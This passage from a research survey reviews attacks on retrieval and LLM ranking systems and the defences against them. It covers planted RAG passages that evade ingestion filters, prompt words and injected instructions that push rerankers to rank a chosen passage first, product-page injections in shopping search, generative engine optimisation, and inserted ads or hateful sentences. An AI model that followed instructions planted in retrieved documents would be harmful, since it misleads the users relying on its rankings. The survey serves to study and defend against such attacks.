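Jung and colleagues also found that TrustRAG can greatly reduce accuracy when there is no attack. They tested it on NeoQA, a set of questions about invented events, so the language model can't answer from memory. TrustRAG removed 91 per cent of the retrieved documents, and accuracy fell from 29.1 to 5.8 per cent, close to the 3.3 per cent the model scored with no documents. No setting of TrustRAG's similarity threshold raised accuracy above 12.6 per cent. On HotpotQA, where the model could answer many questions from memory, accuracy fell only from 49.1 to 43.7 per cent. Attack-free tests on old, familiar questions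 can therefore miss most of the accuracy loss a filter causes.

Attackers can also vary their passages in simpler ways. *ShieldRAG* (2026) notes that passages from several attack methods have no consistent character, so it is hard to remove all of them by clustering. *Divide and Doubt* (2026) describes sets of planted passages that support the same claim with different document styles, framings and wording.

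### Checks when documents enter the collection

A search system could also try to block planted passages before it indexes them. Pathak and Sharma studied a filter that checks each new document against 5,570 sample queries and counts how many would return it in their top ten results. The filter rejects documents with unusually high counts, using a threshold that also rejects 1 per cent of ordinary documents. This stops hubs, which are documents that rank highly for many unrelated queries.

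An attacker who targets one query doesn't need a hub. Pathak and Sharma placed ten vectors close to a target query and moved them slightly away from the average query, so that each matched few of the samples. The gate admitted nearly all of them, and they filled almost all of the top ten places in a collection of 100,000 documents. When the researchers wrote the passages as ordinary text, a language model repeated the planted claim for 88 per cent of the target queries.

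Checking whole batches helps only partly. The researchers added one test for near-duplicates and another for documents that match the same sample queries. An attacker who spread the vectors out still took an average of 4.5 of the ten places, even when the tests could reject up to 10 per cent of legitimate batches.

They argue that no better test of this kind exists. Let A be the distribution of attack batches and B the distribution of honest batches of the same size on one topic. For any check that uses only the documents' vectors and the sample queries,

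share of attacks caught − share of honest batches flagged ≤ TV(A, B)

TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that A and B give to the same set of batches. Suppose batches can only be tight, medium or loose, with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent for attackers and 40, 30 and 30 per cent for honest users. The distance is 0.1, so a check that flags 1 per cent of honest batches can catch at most 11 per cent of attacks. The inequality holds because the check must treat identical batches alike, whoever sent them. The attacker can choose how widely to spread the vectors, and will pick the spread that minimizes the distance.

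The inequality is sound, but it rules out a useful check only if the distance is close to zero, and the evidence for that is weaker. Pathak and Sharma trained a classifier on thousands of batches, using every feature they could compute from the vectors and sample queries. It perfectly separated attacks from real batches, including ones on niche topics. It failed only when they moved real batches to the kind of location an attacker would use. With those included, it caught 4.2 per cent of attacks while flagging 1 per cent of honest batches overall. The result therefore depends on how often honest users upload documents that land in such locations. One classifier's failure also doesn't prove that all others would fail.

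The paper's claim to defeat "every ingestion-time filter" is too broad, because its argument doesn't cover checks that read the text or verify who submitted it. The paper does show that a perplexity filter missed its fluent passages, but that is only one way to check text.

They also built a detector that runs when people search. It flags a query if recently added documents fill its results and few other queries retrieve them, since a variety of queries usually retrieve legitimate new material. In a test with 300 attacks and 300 legitimate uploads, it caught every attack with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. An attacker could respond by waiting until the planted passages no longer count as recent, or by sending fake queries to make them look popular.

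## Text addressed to the ranking model (from 2024)

When documents are included in a reranker's prompt, an attacker can write text aimed at the ranking model. The first tests added single words from the prompt to documents, and later ones added whole instructions.

### Words from the prompt

monoT5 is a reranker made from T5. Its input has three labels: "Query:" before the query, "Document:" before the passage, and "Relevant:" at the end with nothing after it. The model learned in training to continue with "true" or "false", and the score is the probability of "true". T5 processes the whole input as one sequence, so a passage that contains "relevant" or "true" puts extra copies of these words next to the prompt's own.

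In *Analyzing Adversarial Attacks on Sequence-to-Sequence Relevance Models*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2024) tested whether adding words from a ranking model's prompt or output to a passage raises its score. In their example, a passage advertising flea remedies scores 0.11 for a query about how long fleas live. Repeating "true" in front of the passage raises its score to 0.46. An attacker needs to know the prompt but not the model's parameters or the query.

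In the full test, Parry and colleagues reranked BM25's top 1,000 passages for each TREC query. They added one to five copies of a word or phrase at the start, at the end or at random points in the passage. The table shows the average number of places passages rose in the ranking on the 2019 queries, using the position and number of copies that worked best.

| Added text | monoT5 small | monoT5 base | monoT5 large | monoT5 3B |
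|---|---|---|---|---|
| "relevant:" | +12.8 | +63.6 | +14.8 | −4.3 |
| "relevant: true" | +5.4 | +31.1 | +4.7 | −5.1 |
| "information:" | +111.7 | +57.4 | −4.3 | +6.2 |
| "information: bar" | +22.1 | +31.6 | +28.2 | +21.5 |
| "important" | −1.7 | −5.2 | +0.8 | +42.3 |

With the base model, adding "relevant:" five times at the start raised the rank of 78 per cent of passages. The flea example isn't typical, because "true" alone lowered passages by nine places on average. "Relevant: false" raised passages by more places (47.4) than "relevant: true", which counts against the idea that the model just repeats a verdict it finds in the passage.

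"Information:" and "bar" were controls, chosen to match the prompt words in length but not to relate to the verdict. Together they raised passages in the rankings of all four models, so the effect isn't specific to the prompt's words. A word followed by a colon may look like another label in the template, but that can't explain why "important", which has no colon, worked so well on the largest model. Larger models weren't generally safer, since each size responded to different words.

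Similar words also affected models that have no such prompt. "Pertinent" raised passages by 30 places with an ELECTRA cross-encoder and by 15 with the dense retriever TAS-B, while synonyms of "relevant" hardly changed ColBERT's rankings. With BM25, no added word raised a passage, and most lowered passages by about 22 places.

Passages far down the list gained the most. Even when every non-relevant passage carried its most effective addition, monoT5's nDCG over the top ten fell only from 0.70 to 0.67. When a language model worked the prompt words into passages more naturally, the passages rose about three places at most with the base model.

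### Instructions inside a document

Rerankers made from general-purpose language models can follow instructions written in the passages they rank. In *The Ranking Blind Spot*, Qian, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested two kinds of these instructions. The first tells the model to stop judging relevance and do a different task that leads it to choose the passage containing the instruction. The second keeps the ranking task but redefines relevance so that this passage always qualifies.

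They used pairwise, listwise and setwise prompts. A setwise prompt shows the model a few passages and asks for the best one. In each trial, they took a passage the model had not put first, added the instruction and ran the model again. The attack succeeded if the model now put that passage first.

*The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with more models. The table gives success rates on the 2019 TREC queries with the instruction at the end of the passage. It omits task replacement in listwise prompts because an error in the original instruction led to invalid outputs.

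| Model | Pairwise, task replaced | Pairwise, relevance redefined | Setwise, task replaced | Setwise, relevance redefined | Listwise, relevance redefined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL (3B) | 4.4% | 3.0% | 6.3% | 5.3% | no valid output |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 99.6% | 3.3% | 73.0% | 70.6% | 18.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.7% | 8.0% | 87.2% | 83.8% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.9% | 95.4% | 90.0% | 96.3% | 97.2% |
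| Llama-3.3-70B | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.0% | 100.0% | 97.5% | 100.0% | 99.8% |

Larger models were generally more vulnerable, especially to text that redefined relevance. This may be because they follow instructions more reliably, wherever those instructions appear. One exception was Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model in its family, which followed the new definition in 75 per cent of pairwise trials, compared with 3 per cent for the 1.7-billion-parameter version.

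Only the two Flan-T5 models consistently resisted such text. In these models, an encoder processes the whole input in both directions before a decoder generates the output, whereas the other models process text from left to right. Yin and colleagues suggest that this design helps, but they tested it in only two small models from the same family. Single words could still change the rankings of monoT5, which has the same design, so the design doesn't protect against every kind of added text. Flan-T5-XL is a competent reranker, with an nDCG of 0.695 on unaltered passages, compared with 0.729 for Llama-3.3-70B.

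To measure the damage to a full ranking, they added instructions to every passage graded 0 among BM25's top 100 and reranked the list with setwise prompts. The most damaging version reduced Llama's nDCG to 0.074, below the 0.506 of BM25's ranking. Flan-T5-XL's nDCG stayed between 0.691 and 0.714. For 14 of the 15 models, instructions did more harm at the end of a passage than at the start, whereas monoT5 had been affected mostly by words at the start.

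Yin and colleagues acknowledge that few attackers could edit every irrelevant passage on a list. The tests also left out pointwise prompts, which show the model one passage at a time.

### From the product page to the answer

An added instruction can also make a document harder to retrieve. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, tested this in a full shopping-search system. A retriever picked ten Amazon products, Qwen3-8B reranked them with a listwise prompt, and the same model recommended three of the top five. The attacker tried to promote the product in tenth place, which the recommending model would not normally see.

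The table compares a fixed list of ten candidates, which always includes the attacked product, with the full system, which searches again after the edit. The figures are averages over BM25 and a dense retriever.

| Attack | Still retrieved after the edit | Recommended, fixed list | Recommended, full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed instruction | 59% | 44% | 15% |
| Instruction refined by a language model (TAP) | 88% | 57% | 40% |
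| Invented review (CORE) | 92% | 55% | 47% |
| Persuasive reasoning (CORE) | 95% | 50% | 54% |
| Three gradient-based attacks | 71–77% | 1–2% | 1–2% |

The fixed instruction lost most of its effect because it diluted the product description, so the retriever often dropped the product. Persuasive reasoning did better in the full system because its text repeated the shopper's query several times, which helped retrieval. This attack therefore relied partly on keyword stuffing. The gradient-based attacks had already failed on the fixed list, so the retriever wasn't their main obstacle.

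Yin and colleagues also tested filters. Prompt Guard, a small detector from Meta, caught the fixed instructions with an F1 score of 0.96 but missed nearly all the text from CORE and TAP. After further training on attacks against 104 queries, it scored at least 0.90 on all seven attacks when half the documents were attacked. When about one document in ten was attacked, between a quarter and a third of its alarms were false. The training and test documents appear to come from the same seven attacks, and earlier detectors often failed on unfamiliar attacks.

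These results come from one kind of search and one language model, which the researchers chose partly because it was easy to attack.

### What the 40 per cent figure measures

Website owners have a legitimate interest in how AI search treats their pages. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) is the practice of rewriting pages so that AI search uses and cites them more. Its advocates often promise gains of "up to 40 per cent". *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, traces this figure to the paper by Aggarwal and colleagues that introduced the term GEO.

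That experiment gave GPT-3.5-turbo the top five Google results for a query and had it write an answer. The researchers then rewrote one of the five pages and measured its share of the answer's words, giving more weight to words near the beginning. Adding quotations raised the average share from 19.3 to 27.2 per cent, a relative gain of about 41 per cent, while keyword stuffing lowered it to 17.7 per cent. The page was already among the five sources, so the experiment doesn't show that adding quotations would make a search engine find it more often or lead more people to visit it.

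The five shares add up to 100 per cent, so when one page's share rises, the others' combined share falls. A different rewrite, which added citations, raised the share of the fifth-ranked source by 115.1 per cent and lowered that of the first by 30.3 per cent.

Martinez separates the steps that the headline figure leaves out:

chance of a citation = chance that the engine searches × chance that it retrieves the page × chance that it cites a retrieved page

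If an engine always searches, retrieves a page half the time and cites it in 20 per cent of those cases, the page has a 10 per cent chance of being cited overall. If a rewrite raises the chance that the engine cites the page once retrieved by 40 per cent, to 28 per cent, but lowers the chance of retrieval to 35 per cent, the overall chance falls to 9.8 per cent.

According to Martinez, the SAGEO Arena benchmark tested rewrites in a collection of 171,003 documents. Rewriting only the body text made pages about 9 per cent less likely to appear in the retriever's top 20 and 6 per cent less likely to be cited.

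Other tests left out the retrieval step and still found only small gains. *C-SEO Bench* (2025) found that most rewriting methods were ineffective and often lowered a page's rank, and that the gains shrank as more competitors used the same methods. Only three of 54 combinations of method and subject area gave a significant improvement, none of them in question answering. In *GEO-Bench* (2026), four of ten legitimate strategies, including using simpler language and adding technical terms, produced almost no gain on any language-model ranker.

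### Evidence from deployed AI search

Commercial AI search is hard to measure because its sources change often. In one audit that Martinez describes, the pages used in Google's AI Overviews overlapped by only 18 per cent across two months, compared with 45 per cent for ordinary Google results. A page that is cited after being rewritten might therefore have been cited anyway.

Evidence about visitors is even weaker. Watanabe and Nakayashiki studied a website that rewrote some of its pages for AI search. Total visits from ChatGPT rose 5.7-fold, but visits to the unaltered pages also rose 3.5-fold as ChatGPT grew. After adjusting for this growth, they estimated that the rewriting multiplied visits by 1.82. A placebo test gave a p-value of 0.16, so chance could explain the difference. Martinez found no technique that had a lasting effect across platforms on whether engines find a page.

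There is better evidence that text can influence an engine after the engine has retrieved the page. In what Martinez considers the strongest published demonstration, an attack raised the share of answers recommending an invented camera from 34.0 to 59.4 per cent.

*Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studied deployed systems. According to the summary in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026), it found that the retrieval stages of these engines remove older kinds of search spam, but manipulation aimed at the language model that writes the answer still works. This fits the shopping experiment, in which several kinds of text kept most of their effect as long as they preserved the page's match with the query.

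Text can influence a ranking model without giving it an instruction. In *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026) asked two commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, for ranked recommendations. They saved the web pages that each model's search had found, edited one page and gave the model the set again with that change. An attacking program had up to 20 attempts with each of 23 editing techniques to move a chosen business to first place. It succeeded in 62 of 124 trials, and the successful edits worked again in about 80 per cent of new sessions. Plain claims that the business ranked first, and ready-made lists with it at the top, generally worked better than instructions.

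The experiment kept the set of sources fixed, whereas a live search might not have returned the edited pages. Half of the trials failed, even with 20 attempts each.

Kriplani and Wang (2026), in *Characterizing Adversarial GEO via Implicit Brand Injection*, changed one sentence in each of 1,000 articles to mention an invented brand without recommending it. In the best case, the retriever placed the passage with the brand in its top ten for 82.2 per cent of queries. The brand appeared in up to 62.7 per cent of answers. The queries that produced the 82.2 per cent figure came from the articles, so the articles would probably have ranked well without the brand.

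Rewritten pages with no false claims or hidden instructions are especially hard to filter. Li and colleagues therefore trained a reranker to place the original page, or another relevant page, above the rewritten one. They also gave the answering model written advice on choosing sources, refined using earlier successes and failures. Together, these defences cut the average success rate of seven GEO attacks from 50.32 to 6.20 per cent while preserving 94.12 per cent of the use of legitimate evidence. But the reranker learns to demote a style that honest publishers also use, such as including statistics and citations.

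## Off-topic, hateful and emotional sentences in documents (from 2024)

Some people want to add unrelated messages, such as advertisements or insults, to a page. The page only has to stay high enough in the rankings for people to see it, so the added text doesn't have to raise its rank. Most searchers would want the page to rank lower, because the message makes it a slightly worse answer. Since 2024, researchers have measured how far neural rankers lower these pages and whether hateful or emotional wording makes a difference.

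### Where an advertisement costs the least

In *Exploiting Positional Bias for Query-Agnostic Generative Content in Search*, Parry, MacAvaney and Ganguly (2024) first tested added text whose relevance was known. They took BM25's top 100 passages for each TREC query from 2019 and added text to one passage at a time. The relevant text came from passages that assessors had graded 2 or 3 for the same query. Other text came from passages graded 0 or 1, which were close to the topic but didn't answer the query, or from passages judged for other queries. With the neural models, relevant text raised passages by 12 to 18 places on average. The table shows the average number of places a passage moved for the other two kinds of text, with a plus sign for a rise.

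| Source of the added text | Position | BM25 | ColBERT | monoT5 | Contriever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same query, graded 0 or 1 | Start | +0.9 | +7.3 | +7.5 | +7.6 |
| Same query, graded 0 or 1 | End | +0.9 | +7.7 | +8.5 | +6.9 |
| Other queries | Start | −18.1 | −5.8 | −9.1 | −13.6 |
| Other queries | Middle | −18.1 | −1.5 | −4.7 | −7.5 |
| Other queries | End | −18.1 | +0.3 | −1.9 | −4.9 |

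The *ABNIRML* tests did not settle whether adding any sentence raises a text's score in neural models, or only adding one related to the query. Here, related text raised passages' scores and unrelated text usually lowered them. When the unrelated text came last, the penalty was small, and about 45 per cent of passages scored higher than before with ColBERT, 35 per cent with monoT5 and 32 per cent with Contriever.

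Parry and colleagues then inserted five promotional sentences that Wikipedia's editors had rejected, on subjects such as Finlandia vodka and Honda motorcycles. They also had the language models Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 write a sentence that promoted the same thing using words from the passage. In a passage on high blood pressure, one generated sentence suggested that the vodka "may help you relax after a long day".

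With the three neural models, the copied sentences lowered passages by 9.6 to 12.9 places when placed at the start and by 3.2 to 4.6 places at the end. GPT-3.5's sentences lowered them by only 1.8 to 3.1 places at the end. With BM25, the copied sentences lowered passages by 17.0 places. GPT-3.5's lowered them by 10.5, probably less because they repeated some of the query's words. None of these advertisements raised a passage's rank on average.

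The researchers suggest that a relevant sentence influences the vectors of the text after it, so an advertisement that follows a good answer seems more relevant than it is. They call this "attention bleed-through". Moving unrelated text from just before the most relevant sentence to just after it reduced the passage's fall in monoT5's ranking from 6.9 places to 3.0, which supports this idea. But the move also puts the unrelated text later in the passage, which could itself explain the smaller fall.

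The position of text within a document also has its own effect. Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues (2026), in *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings*, joined three to six Wikipedia articles into one document and tried them in different orders. With both embedding models they tested, the document's vector was most similar to whichever article came first. An advertisement at the start of a page may therefore take the place where relevant text would have counted most.

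This bias depends partly on training. Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, trained eight models on documents with the answer at the beginning, in the middle or at the end. The models favoured the position they had seen in training. Training on a balanced mixture of positions reduced their sensitivity to position by 56 to 87 per cent.

Parry and colleagues also trained a classifier on news text labelled for propaganda to detect the added sentences. When it read each passage as a whole, it caught 14 per cent of the copied sentences and 23 per cent of GPT-3.5's. When it read one short stretch at a time, it caught 96 per cent of the copied sentences and 49 per cent of GPT-3.5's. The precision they report implies that it also flagged about 8 per cent of clean passages.

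### Arbitrary sentences in good answers

In *Illusions of Relevance*, Tamber and Lin (2025) measured how often a passage containing an arbitrary sentence still reaches the top of the results. They tested five dense retrievers, four rerankers and two LLM relevance judges on 97 TREC queries. For each query, they took a highly relevant passage, usually the one the model scored highest, and inserted a random sentence from MS MARCO. They repeated this with five different sentences.

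The retrievers searched the whole collection, while the rerankers sorted BM25's top 100 passages. The attacker in this study adds an edited passage without removing the original, so the edited passage has to outscore the original to rank first. Each table cell gives the percentage of trials in which the edited passage ranked first, then the percentage in which it ranked in the top five. For the two judges, the numbers are the percentages graded 3, the highest grade, and at least 2.

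| Model | One sentence, start | One sentence, middle | One sentence, end | Two sentences, start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-base (retriever) | 2.5 / 34.2 | 4.3 / 48.9 | 6.8 / 59.6 | 0.8 / 16.1 |
| BGE-large (retriever) | 8.7 / 56.3 | 9.1 / 68.9 | 10.7 / 76.3 | 3.5 / 34.6 |
| E5, fine-tuned (retriever) | 9.9 / 66.4 | 12.4 / 73.6 | 23.1 / 83.7 | 3.1 / 39.2 |
| E5, not fine-tuned (retriever) | 3.5 / 33.2 | 13.2 / 59.4 | 15.9 / 53.8 | 2.7 / 21.9 |
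| Arctic-base (retriever) | 8.9 / 56.1 | 12.2 / 77.7 | 14.0 / 83.9 | 2.5 / 32.2 |
| MiniLM (reranker) | 0.4 / 62.5 | 4.9 / 84.1 | 6.8 / 92.6 | 0.2 / 42.9 |
| monoT5-base (reranker) | 0.4 / 57.3 | 4.7 / 84.7 | 16.7 / 96.9 | 0.4 / 34.8 |
| monoT5-large (reranker) | 0.0 / 42.1 | 2.3 / 77.1 | 1.4 / 88.0 | 0.0 / 29.1 |
| RankT5-base (reranker) | 7.2 / 74.4 | 4.9 / 85.4 | 14.2 / 97.3 | 3.1 / 55.9 |
| GPT-4o (judge) | 53.2 / 97.9 | 31.7 / 94.6 | 30.6 / 96.1 | 55.7 / 99.0 |
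| Llama-3.1-8B (judge) | 22.6 / 59.5 | 25.1 / 70.8 | 17.6 / 59.8 | 13.2 / 61.6 |

The retrievers and rerankers usually lowered the passage's score, but not by much. When the sentence was at the end, the edited passage stayed in the top five in 54 to 97 per cent of trials and outranked its original in up to 23 per cent. A second unrelated sentence lowered the top-five rates for all nine models, as it should.

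GPT-4o, by contrast, gave the top grade more often when the sentence came at the start, and a second sentence made no real difference. The top grade, 3, is for a passage "dedicated to the query" that contains the exact answer, while a 2 allows for an answer "hidden amongst extraneous information". A good passage with one stray sentence arguably deserves a 2, so only the 3s are clear mistakes.

Using a larger model didn't reliably protect against these edits. BGE-large kept the edited passages in the top five more often than BGE-base, but monoT5-large did so less often than monoT5-base.

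An attacker can also generate a new passage instead of copying an existing one. Tamber and Lin had GPT-4o write a relevant passage of about 100 words for each query and put a random sentence at the start. These passages ranked first in 35.7 per cent of trials with BGE-large and 25.2 per cent with monoT5-large, compared with 8.7 and 0 per cent for edited passages from the collection. The comparison favours the generated passages because they didn't have to outrank a clean original. A judge grades each passage separately, which removes that advantage, yet GPT-4o gave 98.6 per cent of the generated passages a 3. GPT-4o had written the passages itself, which may have raised their grades.

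### Queries pasted into unrelated text

The opposite attack starts with an irrelevant passage and adds the query. Tamber and Lin used random MS MARCO passages and "scrambled" ones, which are strings of random words of the same length. The next table gives the percentages of these passages that ranked first and in the top five when the query was pasted at the start.

| Model | Random passage, query once | Random passage, query three times | Scrambled words, query once | Scrambled words, query three times |
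|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-large | 0.0 / 1.4 | 12.0 / 34.0 | 3.5 / 18.6 | 38.6 / 73.4 |
| E5, not fine-tuned | 6.8 / 18.4 | 14.6 / 37.5 | 20.4 / 43.1 | 47.8 / 72.2 |
| MiniLM | 13.0 / 36.9 | 24.7 / 50.9 | 8.9 / 35.9 | 20.2 / 48.0 |
| monoT5-large | 4.5 / 25.6 | 27.2 / 57.1 | 16.7 / 44.5 | 39.0 / 72.8 |

Repetition helped greatly, so these models are still vulnerable to a form of keyword stuffing. Adding only the query's keywords worked less well than adding the whole query. Scrambled words generally ranked higher than real passages, except with MiniLM. Tamber and Lin suggest that the query has more influence when the surrounding text has no coherent subject, but they did not test this.

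The judges mostly did not give these passages high scores. GPT-4o gave a 3 to at most 0.2 per cent of them. Llama's main failure was giving at least a 2 to 22.3 per cent of scrambled passages with the keywords at the end.

The type of query also mattered. When the query was pasted once into a random passage, monoT5-large ranked that passage first for 85.2 per cent of SciFact queries, compared with less than 5 per cent of TREC queries. SciFact's queries are claims, so a pasted query reads like a statement. Pasting the query into a passage already ranked fifth moved that passage to first in 71.1 per cent of cases with monoT5-large and 54.6 per cent with BGE-large.

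### Hateful and random sentences of equal length

To test whether models penalise hateful text, Tamber and Lin took sentences from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-generated hate speech, and kept those that people or classifiers had labelled toxic. For comparison, they chose MS MARCO sentences with the same distribution of lengths. They then put one sentence at the start of each relevant passage.

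| Model | Random: first / top five (%) | Hateful: first / top five (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BGE-base | 4.3 / 43.9 | 4.7 / 49.9 |
| BGE-large | 13.8 / 70.1 | 18.6 / 79.4 |
| E5, fine-tuned | 16.5 / 73.6 | 20.8 / 79.8 |
| E5, not fine-tuned | 3.1 / 36.7 | 4.9 / 39.2 |
| Arctic-base | 11.3 / 64.1 | 15.5 / 73.4 |
| MiniLM | 1.0 / 68.0 | 0.2 / 68.9 |
| monoT5-base | 0.6 / 64.7 | 0.2 / 68.0 |
| monoT5-large | 1.2 / 52.4 | 0.2 / 60.6 |
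| RankT5-base | 13.2 / 81.0 | 15.1 / 90.3 |

| Judge | Random: grade 3 / at least 2 (%) | Hateful: grade 3 / at least 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.1 / 98.9 | 41.4 / 96.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9 / 62.6 | 26.7 / 59.4 |

On the top-five measure, none of the nine retrievers and rerankers lowered hateful passages more than random ones. GPT-4o penalised hate but still gave 41.4 per cent of the hateful passages the highest grade.

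Without matching the lengths of random and hateful sentences, the effect of hate would have looked about twice as large. In the earlier test, where lengths were not matched, BGE-large put passages with a random sentence first in 8.7 per cent of trials. This rose to 13.8 per cent with random sentences of ToxiGen's lengths, and to 18.6 per cent with hateful sentences.

Even so, the results don't show that hate raises a score. For BGE-large, the gap of 4.8 points in first places is only about twice the standard error, and that assumes all 485 trials were independent. They weren't, because each query appears five times. The gap in the top five is clearer, but the two sets of sentences differ in more than hatefulness. A random MS MARCO sentence might give a drug's dosage or a town's population, while ToxiGen's sentences are machine-written remarks about groups of people. A specific fact on another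 subject might pull a passage's vector further from the query than a vague remark would, whatever its tone.

### Classifiers and a stricter prompt

Tamber and Lin trained two classifiers to recognise passages with inserted text. They trained both on the same kinds of pasted queries and keywords, but also used relevant passages with inserted sentences, which were random for one classifier and hateful for the other. The table gives the range of error rates over seven test sets.

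| Error | Trained with random sentences | Trained with hateful sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged a genuine passage | 0.3–3.2% | 0.4–12.6% |
| Missed a random sentence | 0.5–8.9% | 12.2–26.3% |
| Missed a hateful sentence | 0.6–12.7% | 0.4–5.3% |
| Missed a pasted query | 0.0–2.2% | 0.0–11.6% |

The classifier trained with random sentences also detected hateful ones well, except on TREC-COVID, a set of papers about COVID-19, where it missed 12.7 per cent. The classifier trained with hateful sentences did not detect random ones well, and it flagged 12.6 per cent of genuine passages in FiQA, perhaps because FiQA's forum posts often contain coarse language.

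Even a low rate of false alarms is a problem in a large collection. The classifier trained with random sentences flagged 1.2 per cent of MS MARCO, or about 106,000 passages. If manipulated passages are rare, almost all of these alarms are false.

The researchers also gave GPT-4o a stricter prompt, which told it to give a 0 to passages with irrelevant harmful content and not to give a 3 to passages with completely unrelated content. On the 2019 queries, averaged over positions and numbers of insertions, the share receiving a 3 fell from 24.0 to 0.9 per cent for hateful passages and from 42.5 to 9.8 per cent for passages with random sentences. About 90 per cent of passages with random sentences still received at least a 2, which the new prompt allows.

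The stricter prompt made GPT-4o's grades less accurate on ordinary passages. Their average distance from the human assessors' grades rose from 0.56 to 0.64 on the 2019 queries and from 0.46 to 0.56 on the 2020 ones.

### Praise without product facts

In *ANTIDOTE*, Hou, Geng and colleagues (2026) studied enthusiastic rather than hateful language, in systems where a language model searches a shop and ranks products for the user. They collected products in 20 categories from two Chinese online shops, JD and Taobao, with an average of 52 products per list. Only about 20 per cent of the review text they sampled described a specific feature of the product, the delivery or the service. Much of the rest was general praise.

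For each category, they used the product that the model ranked last as the fixed target. They added one sentence of praise, such as a remark that this was "the best purchase I have ever made", to 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent of its reviews. The original reviews stayed in place, and the new sentences mentioned no product features. GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B each ranked the whole list from best to worst, with the candidates in random order.

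The target product rose with both models, and it rose further with each larger dose. It was chosen because it ranked last, so it could hardly do anything but rise when a model ranked the list again. Chance could therefore explain a rise, but not one that keeps growing with the dose.

However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of tone. Each added sentence also made the reviews longer, and the experiment didn't test neutral sentences of the same length, such as a remark about the day the parcel came. Praise is also relevant when ranking products from best to worst. A person might reasonably take many enthusiastic reviews as some evidence of quality, though weak, so the models' mistake may be giving repeated praise too much weight.

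The defence, called Sieve, replaces the reviews with a short list of claims before the model ranks the products:

1. A language model extracts each claim as an aspect, an observation and a positive or negative sign. It discards praise or criticism that isn't about a specific aspect.
2. It merges claims that mean the same thing and records only whether each claim occurs, not how often.

If 30 reviews call a fan quiet and two call it noisy, the list has one positive and one negative entry for noise, so repeating a claim doesn't give it more weight. The drawback is that a fault reported by one buyer looks the same as a fault reported by 100.

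With the full defence, adding praise to all the reviews raised the target by only two places on Taobao with either model. With extraction but no merging, the target rose 13 places with GPT-5.5 and 17 with Qwen3.5. Extraction should have discarded the praise, so some of it probably got through as claims, and merging then kept the repetitions from adding up.

Sieve doesn't check whether a claim is true. When Hou and colleagues added invented product claims to every review, the target rose 40 places with GPT-5.5 and 44 with Qwen3.5. Sieve reduced these gains to 14 and 16 places. Used alone, it also raised the share of suitable products in the top ten from 56.0 to 57.1 per cent with GPT-5.5 on Taobao. It increased the tokens processed per recommendation from about 87,000 to 150,000, although a shop could prepare the lists of claims in advance.

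### Emotive writing styles

Emotion can also run through a whole document. *Writing Style Matters* (2024) took Wikipedia passages that answered queries from Natural Questions and used GPT-4o to rewrite each one in nine styles. The styles included plain language, slang with emojis, an energetic and motivational style, a friendly style with personal anecdotes, and an expressive style with metaphors and storytelling. Each search model then ranked the original and its nine rewrites by their similarity to the query.

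Most of the current embedding models in the test ranked the originals or the plain versions highest. The slang, motivational, friendly and expressive versions tended to come last. The paper measures the strength of a model's preferences as

unfairness = (highest average rank − lowest average rank) × standard deviation of the average ranks

If the ten versions' average ranks run from 1.5 to 8.5 with a standard deviation of 2.3, the score is 7 × 2.3 = 16.1. A model that treated every style alike would score 0. BM25 scored 1.1 and gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, which nearly always put the original first, scored 19.3.

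Fine-tuning seems to matter more than the underlying language model. SFR-Embedding-2_R scored 16.1, while another retriever also built on Mistral-7B scored much lower. The preferences also changed with the query. When GPT-4o rewrote the queries in slang with emojis, most models ranked the slang documents highest, so those documents had ranked low earlier partly because their style didn't match the queries.

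The motivational, friendly and expressive rewrites were also longer than the originals and shared fewer words with them, so their low ranks may have little to do with emotion. The slang version was about as long as the original but differed in vocabulary, spelling and formality. BM25 ranked the friendly version close to the original, which suggests that it still contained the query's words. Missing query words therefore probably don't explain its low rank in the neural models, but its length and anecdotes could.

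*Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026) provides separate evidence that wordiness matters. It compared texts with a wordier rewrite that kept every fact and a near-copy with one fact changed, such as "beryllium" in place of "magnesium". A small embedding model gave the near-copy the higher similarity to the original in 99.58 per cent of 8,327 cases.

The near-copy's lead grew with the length of the rewrite, from an average of 0.12 for the quarter of rewrites that expanded the text least to 0.22 for the quarter that expanded it most. Longer rewrites probably also changed more of the wording, so length may not be the only cause. Adeola compared texts with texts, so the size of the effect could differ for queries. But the result shows that a wordy style can reduce similarity even if its tone has no effect.

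### How to test tone alone

Neither these experiments nor the token searches that turned up disaster words changed only the emotional charge of the text. A direct test could use pairs of short sentences that differ in one word, such as "The noise alarmed the neighbours" and "The noise reached the neighbours". The two words should match in topic, frequency, grammar and number of tokens. Readers would rate how pleasant and how intense each sentence is, and confirm that both sound natural.

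For a query unrelated to either sentence, the model would score the same passage three times: alone, with the neutral sentence and with the charged one. Two subtractions then separate the effects:

effect of the insertion = score with neutral sentence − score of the passage alone

effect of the tone = score with charged sentence − score with neutral sentence

If the three scores are 7.0, 6.4 and 6.1, the insertion lowers the score by 0.6 and the charged word lowers it by another 0.3. To judge whether 0.3 matters, researchers could compare it with the usual gap between neighbouring results, as *ABNIRML* did.

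One pair proves little, because replacing any word changes the meaning slightly. The test would need hundreds of pairs on many subjects, with pleasant and unpleasant words at both high and low intensity. It would also need pairs that swap one neutral word for another, to show how much an ordinary replacement changes the score. The results would be evidence that tone itself has an effect only if charged words moved scores further than neutral swaps did, or more consistently in one direction.

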